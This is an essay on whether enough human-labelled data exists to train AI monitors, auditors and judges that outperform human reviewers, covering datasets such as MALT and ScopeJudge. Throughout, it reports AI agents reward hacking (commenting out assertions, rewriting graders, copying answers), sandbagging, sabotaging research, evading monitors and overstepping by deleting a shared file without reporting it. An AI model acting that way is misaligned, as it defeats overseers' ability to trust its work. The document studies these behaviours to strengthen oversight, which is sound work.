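# Is there enough human-generated data to train AI overseers that surpass humans?

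## What AI overseers do and why their training data matters

An AI overseer is an AI system trained or used to judge, monitor or audit another AI system. Developers want overseers because AI models increasingly work as agents, which pursue a goal by running commands and reading the results for long stretches with little human involvement. An agent leaves a transcript of what it wrote and did, and a person or another AI system has to read it. Overseers learn to do this from data, but people have recorded far less oversight work than ordinary text and code. It is still unclear whether that shortage limits how good overseers can become.

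### Reading a transcript for cheating

In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a typical oversight job. Its staff test coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. A program scores each attempt by running unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code's behavior. In one task, an assertion (a check inside the code itself) failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's model o4-mini instead disabled the assertion by commenting it out, which passed the tests without fixing the bug.

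The trick in that transcript is obvious at the right line, but finding the line is expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts in its tests, each as long as dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Investigations of real incidents can be far bigger. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Spot checks cost less, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that they may miss behaviour as rare as cheating. CAISI's staff therefore used an AI tool to search the transcripts, and people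 confirmed the successful cheating it found.

That tool is a monitor, an overseer that reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reproduces the instructions for another monitor. Its designers number every command in the monitored agent's transcript, define cheating with examples such as editing a grader or fabricating logs, and tell the monitor to return only the numbers of the offending commands. For an honest session, it should return an empty list. AI companies also run monitors over the agents their own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, which starts with probes on a model's internal activity, continues with a reviewing model and an investigative agent, and ends with a human response.

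An auditor questions and tests a model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors that hold long conversations with a target model, across many scenarios, and probe for anything concerning. An auditor therefore needs models to practise on, whereas a monitor can learn from finished transcripts with verdicts attached.

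A critic points out faults in another model's output, as a code reviewer does. A judge is a person or model that scores an output, an audit or a debate. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. In that test, Claude Sonnet 5 traced each number an agent reported back to the run that produced it, then scored the attempt from 0 to 10. The paper calls this model an auditor, though it does a judge's job. Researchers use these terms loosely, and one model can fill all four roles under different instructions.

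### How models learn, and from what

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. People don't need to label this data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Pretraining gives an overseer general knowledge, such as what an assertion is and what ordinary debugging looks like. But the data probably includes very few examples of someone carefully reading an agent's transcript and explaining where the agent cheated.

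Fine-tuning on examples comes next. Each example pairs an input with the output the developers want. For a monitor, this might be a transcript plus a label, which records the correct answer, such as that the session was honest or that the agent cheated at command 14. People can write labels, and so can models or programs, in which case the result is called synthetic oversight data. In *SHADE Arena*, a study of sabotage by agents, fine-tuning GPT-4o on monitoring responses written by people significantly improved its monitoring on tasks outside the training set. Annotated collections can also be large. *hacktrace* (2026) provides 173,561 annotated coding transcripts for training monitors that read a coding agent's internal states.

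In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers don't need to write ideal answers, but they do need many tasks and a way to score every attempt. They can score attempts with a reward model, which they train on human comparisons of outputs. They can also use verifiable rewards, which are computed automatically, for instance by matching a known answer or running unit tests. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can check millions of attempts. A program can't check whether a monitor was right about a transcript unless someone already knows what happened in it.

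Automatic checks also have a weakness. In the o4-mini case, the evaluators wanted the bug fixed, but the grader measured whether the tests passed. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a score to raise it instead of doing the task well. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training an AI model for office work, counts ordinary errors and unfinished work as reward hacking only if the agent uses them to influence its evaluation. In a blunter case from Hall and Thompson's article, OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system for solving programming contest problems. Its code shared a library with the grader, and o3 rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Overseers also hack rewards during training. Some of Rosu and Wang's auditors, which were rewarded for concerning findings, learned to manufacture alarming ones.

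*hacktrace* argues for labelling attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, because a monitor that learns only from successful cheats may ignore failed ones. Labelling attempts also provides considerably more data. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common. In some of these attempts, agents edited test files, but the grader restored the files before scoring.

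### Two ways of being wrong

An overseer's miss rate is the share of bad cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Either rate alone can mislead. For example, an overseer that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI critics on code that describes computer hardware, seven models flagged between 96.5% and 100% of 114 faulty designs, but they also routinely rejected correct designs.

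False alarms matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Write $p$ for the share of transcripts that are bad, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

Hall and Thompson tested AI monitors on agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Even if a monitor with that false alarm rate missed nothing, its usefulness would still depend on $p$, for which two sources give realistic values. Hamin and Edelman, introducing CAISI's findings, report the share of test logs in which cheating succeeded, as a lower bound. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge to look for misbehaviour in real coding sessions, such as an agent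 weakening the review of its own work without permission.

| Where the transcripts come from | Bad transcripts | Real cases in 10,000 | False alarms in 10,000 | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, disabled assertions (Hamin and Edelman) | 0.2% | 20 | 499 | 4% |
| Public coding sessions, severe monitor evasion (Zhang) | 1.9% | 190 | about 490 | 28% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, crashed servers (Hamin and Edelman) | 4.8% | 480 | 476 | 50% |

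The same monitor is nearly useless in the top row but fairly useful in the bottom row. CAISI handled this by starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers and then reducing their false alarms. Its staff read the flagged passages, rewrote the criteria, supplied each task's intended solution and added examples of what should not be flagged. This work took human judgement, and CAISI advises evaluators to save the resulting labels for reuse. People produce much oversight data this way, as a by-product of checking monitors.

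Because misbehavior is rare, there are also few examples to train on. *Occamy-1.0* audited 4,352 transcripts and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated runs of a single task. At that rate, confirming a thousand cases would take more than a million transcripts, and if the cases clustered in the same way, a monitor could learn only a few kinds of reward hacking from them.

### What "superhuman" means for an overseer

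A superhuman overseer is better than expert humans at a given oversight task, though not necessarily at anything else. This standard is easier to meet than the word "superhuman" suggests, because people are poor at some of these tasks.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could detect sabotage in research records. A human researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated the work while secretly steering it to wrong conclusions. Twenty-five people with varying experience reviewed the records, with 90 minutes for each, AI assistance and permission to run experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, meaning that a randomly chosen sabotaged record had a 59% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection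 would give 1. They fully identified 17% of the sabotage they encountered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which could not run experiments, reached an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32%.

The study is small, and the 95% intervals for these differences include zero, so the model's lead is likely but unproven. Even if the model does outperform the people in the study, it failed to identify two thirds of the sabotage, so an overseer can surpass humans and still be unreliable.

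General AI progress does seem to improve oversight, since weaker models in the same study scored near or below the human auditors. But an overseer that comes from general progress arrives at the same time as the models it has to oversee. Developers often build their monitors from their own internal models (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*), and those monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. If developers wait for a general model that can reliably catch expert sabotage, a model of the same generation can probably commit it by then, and agents will have been doing consequential work in the meantime.

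Some researchers therefore want to train oversight as a separate skill that can improve faster than general capability. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes a founding idea of the research organisation Transluce, that specialised overseers trained on vast amounts of safety-relevant data could keep pace with rapidly improving models. Rosu and Wang provide some evidence that oversight skill and general capability can develop separately. After reinforcement learning, their auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on auditing tests outside its training. Matching another model is a lower standard than beating human experts.

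### The argument from scarce data

The worry about training data comes down to a short argument:

1. Models become strong at tasks for which training data are plentiful, and stay weaker where data are scarce.
2. Oversight data are scarce compared with the text, code and checkable problems behind general capability.
3. So overseers will lag behind the models they oversee.

Premise 1 fits the rapid progress in mathematics and code, but it is a tendency with exceptions. Fable 5.1 presumably saw few worked examples of research sabotage in training, yet it did at least as well as people who had 90 minutes and a laptop with many tools. Skills can transfer from related tasks, but how much they transfer has to be measured.

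Premise 2 is ambiguous because it could refer to human records of oversight work or to oversight data from any source. Human records may well be scarce while oversight data overall is not, because models and programs can also produce examples. Most of the proposed remedies use such examples.

| Proposed remedy | Premise it denies | How |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more human labels | 2 | Money and expert time can end the scarcity |
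| Generalising beyond human labels | 1 | A model can become strong from few or imperfect labels |
| Automatically checked oversight tasks | 2 | A program scores the overseer, so no person has to label each case |
| Planted faults | 2 | Whoever inserts the fault already knows the right answer |
| Auditors trained on models with hidden behaviours | 2 | Each altered model is a practice case with a known solution |
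| Debate between models | 2 | Verdicts from less expert judges stand in for scarce expert labels |
| Self-play | 2 | One model creates faults and another finds them, so supply grows with compute |

A critic can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Overseers lag only if the models they oversee have more relevant data, and training on large amounts of code does not give a coding agent practice at deceiving a monitor. If useful examples of successful deception are just as scarce, the shortage limits both the overseer and the agent. Checking work may also require less data than doing it, since spotting a commented-out assertion takes less skill than fixing the bug.

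### Enough for what?

Whether there is enough human data depends on the standard, and results that meet one standard often get quoted as if they met another.

The lowest standard for "enough" data is that it can train an overseer to match human reviewers. At this level, human labels can both train and test the overseer, and the standard it has to meet is fixed. *RECLAIM*'s judge is near this level. Three people scored all 396 agent runs, one person per run, and the judge's verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives it found, and a perfect score is 1. An overseer at this level is already valuable because it reads in minutes what would take a person far longer.

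It is harder to measure how much data an overseer needs to surpass human reviewers. When *RECLAIM*'s judge and a human grader disagree, the disagreement lowers the judge's score, even if the human misread the log. On such a test, an overseer that was better than its graders would appear to make mistakes. Showing that it is better requires an answer that does not come from the reviewers. Shenoy and colleagues had one because the researcher who committed the sabotage wrote down what it was.

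The numbered argument concerns the third standard, enough to keep pace with improving models, so evidence that an overseer matches or beats people today does not refute its conclusion. Keeping pace requires a steady flow of new data for two reasons. The behaviour to be caught keeps changing, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In a small example from CAISI's records, some agents attempting Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles with a secret string as the answer, searched the internet for published walkthroughs and copied the string out. Among the models tested, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer and more capable ones, succeeded this way. A monitor trained only on successful cheats by the older models would have had no example of this method to learn from.

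## How much human oversight data exists, compared with capability data

A rough count of human records helps test the claim that oversight data are scarce. People have left hundreds of millions of records of their judgments, from code reviews to content moderation, but very few of these are verdicts on what an AI agent did. One of the best-documented public collections of such verdicts covers 2,690 transcripts.

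### Records of people judging work

AI developers have bought preference comparisons in bulk. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta commissioned, and WorldPM later used 15 million from public forums. Comparisons are cheap, but they show only which answer someone preferred, not what was wrong with the other one.

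Marking a solution step by step gives more information than marking it as a whole. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Written critiques take longer to produce and are scarcer. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, contains written human feedback on about 40,000 AI responses.

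People also review each other's work for their own reasons, and some of these reviews are public. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, and others can comment before the change is merged. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, counted about 43 million merged pull requests in an average month in its *Octoverse* report for 2025. Many are merged without a substantive comment, and the rest need a lot of filtering to become training data. For *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), Li, Lu and colleagues ended up with about 138,000 code changes paired with a reviewer's comment.

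Peer review provides even less data, and it can no longer be assumed to be written by humans. ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, received 75,800 for its 2026 meeting. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a 2025 article in *Nature*, the detection company Pangram judged 21% of these to be entirely AI-generated. Anyone collecting recent human judgements from the internet now has to account for AI-generated ones.

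Content moderation leaves by far the most records. Large platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, counted 353 million decisions from eight social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. However, the platforms made many of these decisions automatically, and an overseer can't learn much from the records because they give the reason for each decision but leave out the post that prompted it.

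*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how much context matters to AI judges overseeing hacking agents. The agents were supposed to attack only the systems the user had authorised, and the judges had to stop any command that went out of scope. When eight judges saw each proposed command and a general policy, but not the user's request, their median catch rate was 0.5%. Once they could also see the request, they caught between 60% and 94% of violations.

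Security incident reports have the same weakness as moderation records. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,052 incidents, but companies seldom publish the logs that investigators read, so outsiders learn what happened and not how anyone worked it out. (Public vulnerability records are more numerous, but they describe flaws in software instead of investigations.)

### Transcripts that people have labelled

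None of the records above comes from a person reading an AI agent's transcript. METR released such a dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), in October 2025. METR had begun using AI monitors on its own evaluations but had no verified answers to test them against. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting 403 software and research tasks.

The total of 10,919 transcripts overstates the amount of human review, because contractors and METR's staff reviewed only 2,690 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign because it neither prompted nor detected misbehaviour in them, and it expects about 6% of these benign labels to be wrong.

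Of the reviewed transcripts, 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed a behaviour of interest. METR had induced the behaviour in 1,505 of those, mostly by instructing the model to misbehave. In the other 171 or so, it arose naturally. Of these, 103 show reward hacking, and in 32 the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. The rest show milder behaviours, such as hardcoding an answer or remarking on being in an evaluation. At a 6% error rate, the presumed-benign set would contain about 490 mislabelled transcripts, nearly three times the number of confirmed natural cases.

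METR searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging and found none, so it produced all the sandbagging-related runs by instructing a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed such instructions more consistently than the alternatives. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit those mentions out. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism. It found natural examples of other behaviours through odd scores, automated classification and searches for words like "cheating" and "hack", which favour agents that say what they are doing. METR therefore advises against treating the frequencies in MALT as base rates.

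*ScopeJudge* covers fewer transcripts in much more depth. It uses 100 transcripts of hacking agents, containing 4,897 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, each labelled every call, giving 24,485 judgements in total. The tasks tempted agents to go out of scope, but the dataset keeps violations at the rate at which they occurred, 7.7%, so it contains only about 380 examples of violations.

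The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of calls and disagreed on about 580, which is more than the number of violations. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the other four, the average F1 was 0.78. More testers would make the majority verdict steadier, but they wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the cases.

The researchers judged it infeasible to have several experts label the thousands of other transcripts they had generated. AI verdicts were far cheaper. Eight models, each given five different amounts of context, produced 195,880 verdicts on the same tool calls for about $812, but trustworthy answers to compare those verdicts with are scarce.

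A few other collections add to this data. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 1,518 individually audited attempts at hacking puzzles. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and some deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents from complaints in public posts. A model labelled these reports and nobody has verified them, and almost 80% describe negligible or minor harm. *hacktrace* is by far the largest collection here, with 173,561 annotated transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, one reader would need over 14 years to check them all, so labels at that scale presumably come mostly from models or programs.

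### The same count for capability data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of human-written text good enough for training, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a public code collection of roughly 900 billion tokens.

Tasks with automatic graders are a newer kind of capability data. *Big-Math* (2025) has more than 250,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. *SWE-smith* (2025) has 50,000 software tasks with tests, and it made them largely by using programs and models to break working code from 128 projects. AI companies surely have more of both in private.

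| Data | Unit | Order of magnitude | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability data** | | | |
| Usable public text | Tokens | Hundreds of trillions ($10^{14}$) | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 |
| Public code | Tokens | Hundreds of billions ($10^{11}$) | *The Stack v2*, 2024 |
| Mathematics problems with checkable answers | Tasks | Hundreds of thousands ($10^5$) | *Big-Math*, 2025 |
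| Software tasks with tests | Tasks | Tens of thousands ($10^4$) | *SWE-smith*, 2025 |
| **Oversight data** | | | |
| Merged pull requests, one year | Code changes, many without comments | Hundreds of millions ($10^8$) | GitHub, 2025 |
| Content moderation, 100 days | Decisions, without the content | Hundreds of millions ($10^8$) | Trujillo and colleagues, 2023 |
| Preference comparisons | Labels | Millions to tens of millions ($10^6$ to $10^7$) | *Llama 2*, 2023; WorldPM, 2025 |
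| Marked steps in solutions | Labels | Hundreds of thousands ($10^5$) | PRM800K, 2023 |
| Filtered code review comments | Comments | Hundreds of thousands ($10^5$) | Li and colleagues, 2022 |
| Peer reviews, one conference | Reviews | Tens of thousands ($10^4$) | *Nature*, 2025 |
| Written critiques of AI responses | Responses with feedback | Tens of thousands ($10^4$) | *HelpSteer3*, 2025 |
| Security incidents, one report | Incidents | Tens of thousands ($10^4$) | Verizon, 2025 |
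| Agent actions labelled by experts | Tool calls | Thousands ($10^3$) | Caldwell and colleagues, 2026 |
| Agent transcripts that people reviewed | Transcripts | Thousands ($10^3$) | METR, 2025 |
| Natural misbehaviour among those | Transcripts | Hundreds ($10^2$) | METR, 2025 |

Usable text contains about a hundred billion times as many tokens as MALT has reviewed transcripts. This ratio is very weak evidence of a data shortage for overseers, because tokens, labels and tasks do different things in training.

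A token is a tiny training example, whereas a label is one verdict on an input that may be thousands of tokens long. The verdict itself contains very little information. If a share $p$ of cases is bad, a yes-or-no label carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At *ScopeJudge*'s rate of 7.7% this is 0.39 bits, so the majority verdicts on all 4,897 calls come to about 1,900 bits at most. By Claude Shannon's old estimate of roughly one bit per letter, that is a page of English. Still, a page's worth of labels can be far more useful than a page of ordinary text, because it can show a model which parts of its existing knowledge to apply.

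A model can reuse tasks, so if it attempts each of 50,000 tasks 100 times, the graders produce five million scores. A labelled transcript can also serve as a task if a monitor gets a reward for matching the label, so it is fairer to compare the number of tasks with the number of transcripts. *Big-Math* and *SWE-smith* together have about 300,000 tasks and MALT has 2,690 reviewed transcripts, a ratio of roughly 110 to one. The true disadvantage for oversight is probably somewhat larger, because a monitor can guess a yes-or-no label correctly half the time, while a lucky guess at a mathematics problem is rare.

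So the gap is closer to two orders of magnitude than to eleven. That is still a serious shortage, and it may get worse as the datasets grow, because *SWE-smith*'s method can produce more tasks from more repositories with little human effort, while every new MALT label requires a human reader. The shortage also depends on the subject. PRM800K is as large as many capability datasets, so an overseer that only had to mark mathematics would face little shortage of data.

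### Rare and common misbehaviour

Few transcripts have been reviewed, partly because reading them is slow. When misbehaviour is rare, reviewers have to read many more transcripts to find it, as the *Occamy-1.0* audit showed. If only one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, a reviewer would have to read about ten million to find 1,000 examples. At ten minutes per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take one person more than 800 years.

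A monitor can screen transcripts before people check them. Suppose it misses 20% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of harmless ones, roughly the rates METR found for good monitors on MALT. To catch 1,000 bad transcripts, it would have to screen 12.5 million and would flag about 626,000. At *ScopeJudge*'s average price, a MALT transcript of typical length costs about 20 cents to screen, so the screening would be affordable, at around $2.5 million. But people would need about 50 working years to check the flagged transcripts. The resulting dataset would also leave out the bad transcripts the monitor missed, which are the ones a better monitor most needs to learn from.

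One in 10,000 is a reasonable assumption. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is at most about one in 10,000, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own goals). If the monitor would have caught any such case, which isn't certain, then seeing none in ten million transcripts suggests, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three in ten million.

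Gray Swan, a security company, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

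At a cheating rate of 62.8%, a collector would need only about 1,600 runs to get 1,000 cheats. At 0.8%, it would take 125,000 runs, still 80 times fewer than in the one-in-10,000 example. Cheating is also not confined to one company's tests, since AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

The rates also vary widely with the setting. Kouremetis cites an earlier US government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs on the hacking benchmark Cybench. In the new audit, 37.1% of passes involved cheating under baseline conditions. Part of the difference arises because the second figure counts only passes and leaves out failed attempts. Instructions also mattered, as the strictest anti-cheating prompt reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

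Other agents' behaviour can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

Someone who wants examples of reward hacking can therefore produce thousands easily, but many will repeat the same cheats. Many of Vaid's agents were copying a cheat they had just seen. Gray Swan's runs come from 25 scenarios, each with variants that it repeats five times. A monitor trained on such data could become very good at recognising only a few dozen tricks. There are almost no natural examples of sabotage and scheming, and reading more transcripts won't quickly turn up many.

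### A young field and an old skill

Some of the shortage exists because alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) is a young field. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, lists scarce data among the reasons AI systems might fail to do this research at the level of top human experts, even if they were capable of it and weren't scheming. There are few examples of good work to learn from and few experts who can give feedback. Carlsmith calls this and other practical obstacles extremely serious and offers no clever solution. He adds that a lack of data could turn out to be a more fundamental barrier.

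Carlsmith is writing about research, and I think only part of the argument carries over to oversight.

Few people had read transcripts of long-running AI agents before about 2024, so nobody has decades of experience reading them. But accountants, referees, code reviewers and detectives have long checked whether people cut corners, and they have written about it at length. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which would make even plentiful labels of its quality unreliable. The penetration testers in *ScopeJudge* had an easier question, because they could decide most cases from the user's request.

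Pretraining data includes a lot of this older writing. If just one token in 10,000 of the usable public text came from reviews, audits, bug reports and investigations, that would be 30 billion tokens, many times more than any labelled oversight dataset contains.

Monitors given only instructions perform well enough to suggest that this text helps. On MALT, simple prompted monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. On *ScopeJudge*, the best judge, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, scored an F1 of 0.66, compared with the testers' 0.78. Neither result required training on the dataset's labels, although the models' developers may have used similar data. If pretraining supplies most of the skill, a small number of labels might bring it out, and Carlsmith's worry would be less pressing for overseers than for researchers.

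However, almost half of GLM-5.2's flags were false alarms, and METR doesn't regard a high score on MALT as sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real-world risks. Most published reviews concern honest mistakes, whereas someone hiding sabotage tries to make the work look like what an honest reviewer would approve. Finished audit reports also usually leave out the hours of searching and the suspicions that led nowhere. Claude Fable 5.1 was presumably trained on as much reviewing text as any model, and it still missed most of the sabotage in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. Pretraining seems to reduce the shortage of oversight data a great deal for ordinary checking, but much less for concealed misbehaviour.

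### What companies hold privately

Public counts understate what AI companies have. Meta never released its 1.4 million comparisons. OpenAI can get labelled examples from the recorded incidents and simulated attacks it uses to test its monitoring system, and from its audits of current internal traffic. Gray Swan has 8.5 million conversations from public contests in which people try to make models misbehave, though these are better suited to training misuse filters than agent monitors.

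But private access helps less with serious misbehaviour than you would expect from these numbers. OpenAI's tens of millions of transcripts yielded only those 1,000 or so moderate alerts, many of them staged. A company like this has practically unlimited harmless transcripts, which help reduce false alarms, but it may have no more confirmed, serious, unstaged cases than METR does.

Some of the best data are also kept private so that they remain useful for testing. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items secret to keep them out of training data, and METR's public release of MALT leaves out 3,740 of the 10,919 transcripts, partly to keep a set for testing. Researchers can't fairly test a monitor on the labelled cases they trained it on, so splitting MALT's 171 natural cases evenly would leave about 85 for each purpose. If a monitor caught 90% of the 85 test cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere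 from about 82% to 95%, and it would have only the other 85 examples of natural misbehaviour to learn from.

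## What more human labels buy, and whether a model can surpass its labellers

The simplest response to the shortage is to pay people for more labels. Whether that is worth the money depends on how quickly an overseer improves with more labels and whether it can surpass the people who supplied them. The best evidence on both comes from reward models, because developers have trained them on human comparisons for years and have deliberately varied the number of comparisons.

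### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the score. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, two responses $y_0$ and $y_1$, and a record of which response a person preferred. The model gives each response a score $r$. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 then turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

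$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choice the person made. If the model gave 73% to the chosen response, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose the other response, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the model more.

Suppose 80% of labellers would prefer response A to response B. The average penalty is lowest when A leads by about 1.4 points, so the scores tend to settle there. The minority's choices reduce A's lead, but A still scores higher. The formula doesn't take into account which response is really better, so if 80% of labellers prefer the worse response, the model learns to score it higher.

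### What a hundred times more labels would add

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two responses, and measured how often reward models predicted the choice. For a model with $P$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and $D$ comparisons, they found roughly

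$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^4}$$

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning, going from 80,000 comparisons to 8 million would raise the accuracy of a model with 100 billion parameters by $0.015 \times \ln 100$, or 6.9 percentage points, from 72% to 79%. In base 10, the gain would be only 3 points. Even with natural logarithms, 90% accuracy would take about 13 billion comparisons. All of these figures extrapolate well beyond the roughly 96,000 helpfulness comparisons used to fit the formula, and 90% may be unreachable because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

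We don't know whether monitors improve at the same rate. If they do, a hundred times as many reviewed transcripts as MALT has would also add about seven points. One person would need 22 years to read that many transcripts at ten minutes each.

More recent work also finds steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. A much larger reward model stood in for the human labellers, so the researchers knew the true score of every response. The improvement in true score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million would add a little under 60% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

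A larger reward model can also help without any new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), each doubling of the reward model's size raised the Elo rating of the model trained with it by 116 to 136 points on a fitted trend. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with that lead has a 66% to 69% chance of beating the one trained with the smaller reward model. The trend was uneven, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before answering did slightly better than one with 14 billion.

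### Fifteen million forum votes

People also express preferences without being paid, for example by voting on answers online. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, then tested them on other people's datasets.

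With more data, models of every size became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, which looked good but were off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. On questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, more data improved the largest model on every test but didn't help the smallest on any. On subjective preferences, such as which of two chatbot replies a user liked more, extra data helped none of the models, and some got worse.

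Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. It had apparently learned to favour longer answers. With more data, its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose slowly, and its choices depended less on length. Some of the subjective tests reward length, so a model that stops favouring long answers can lose points on them. But the researchers could not fully explain the lack of improvement.

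This is fairly encouraging for overseers, because their job is much closer to noticing that a plausible answer is wrong than to guessing which reply a user will like. The votes also transferred well between subjects, as models trained only on votes from the site's mathematics board did about as well on general tests as models trained on votes from the whole site.

Forum votes could also replace many purchased labels. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model on forum votes, then fine-tuned it on about 7,000 comparisons. In one test, it identified 89.8% of off-topic or erroneous answers. A model of the same size without the forum training scored 83.1% with those 7,000 comparisons and 87.9% with a different set of about 800,000. On a coding test, forum training raised the score with 7,000 comparisons from 70.5% to 78.8%, but the model trained on the 800,000 comparisons alone scored 82.3%.

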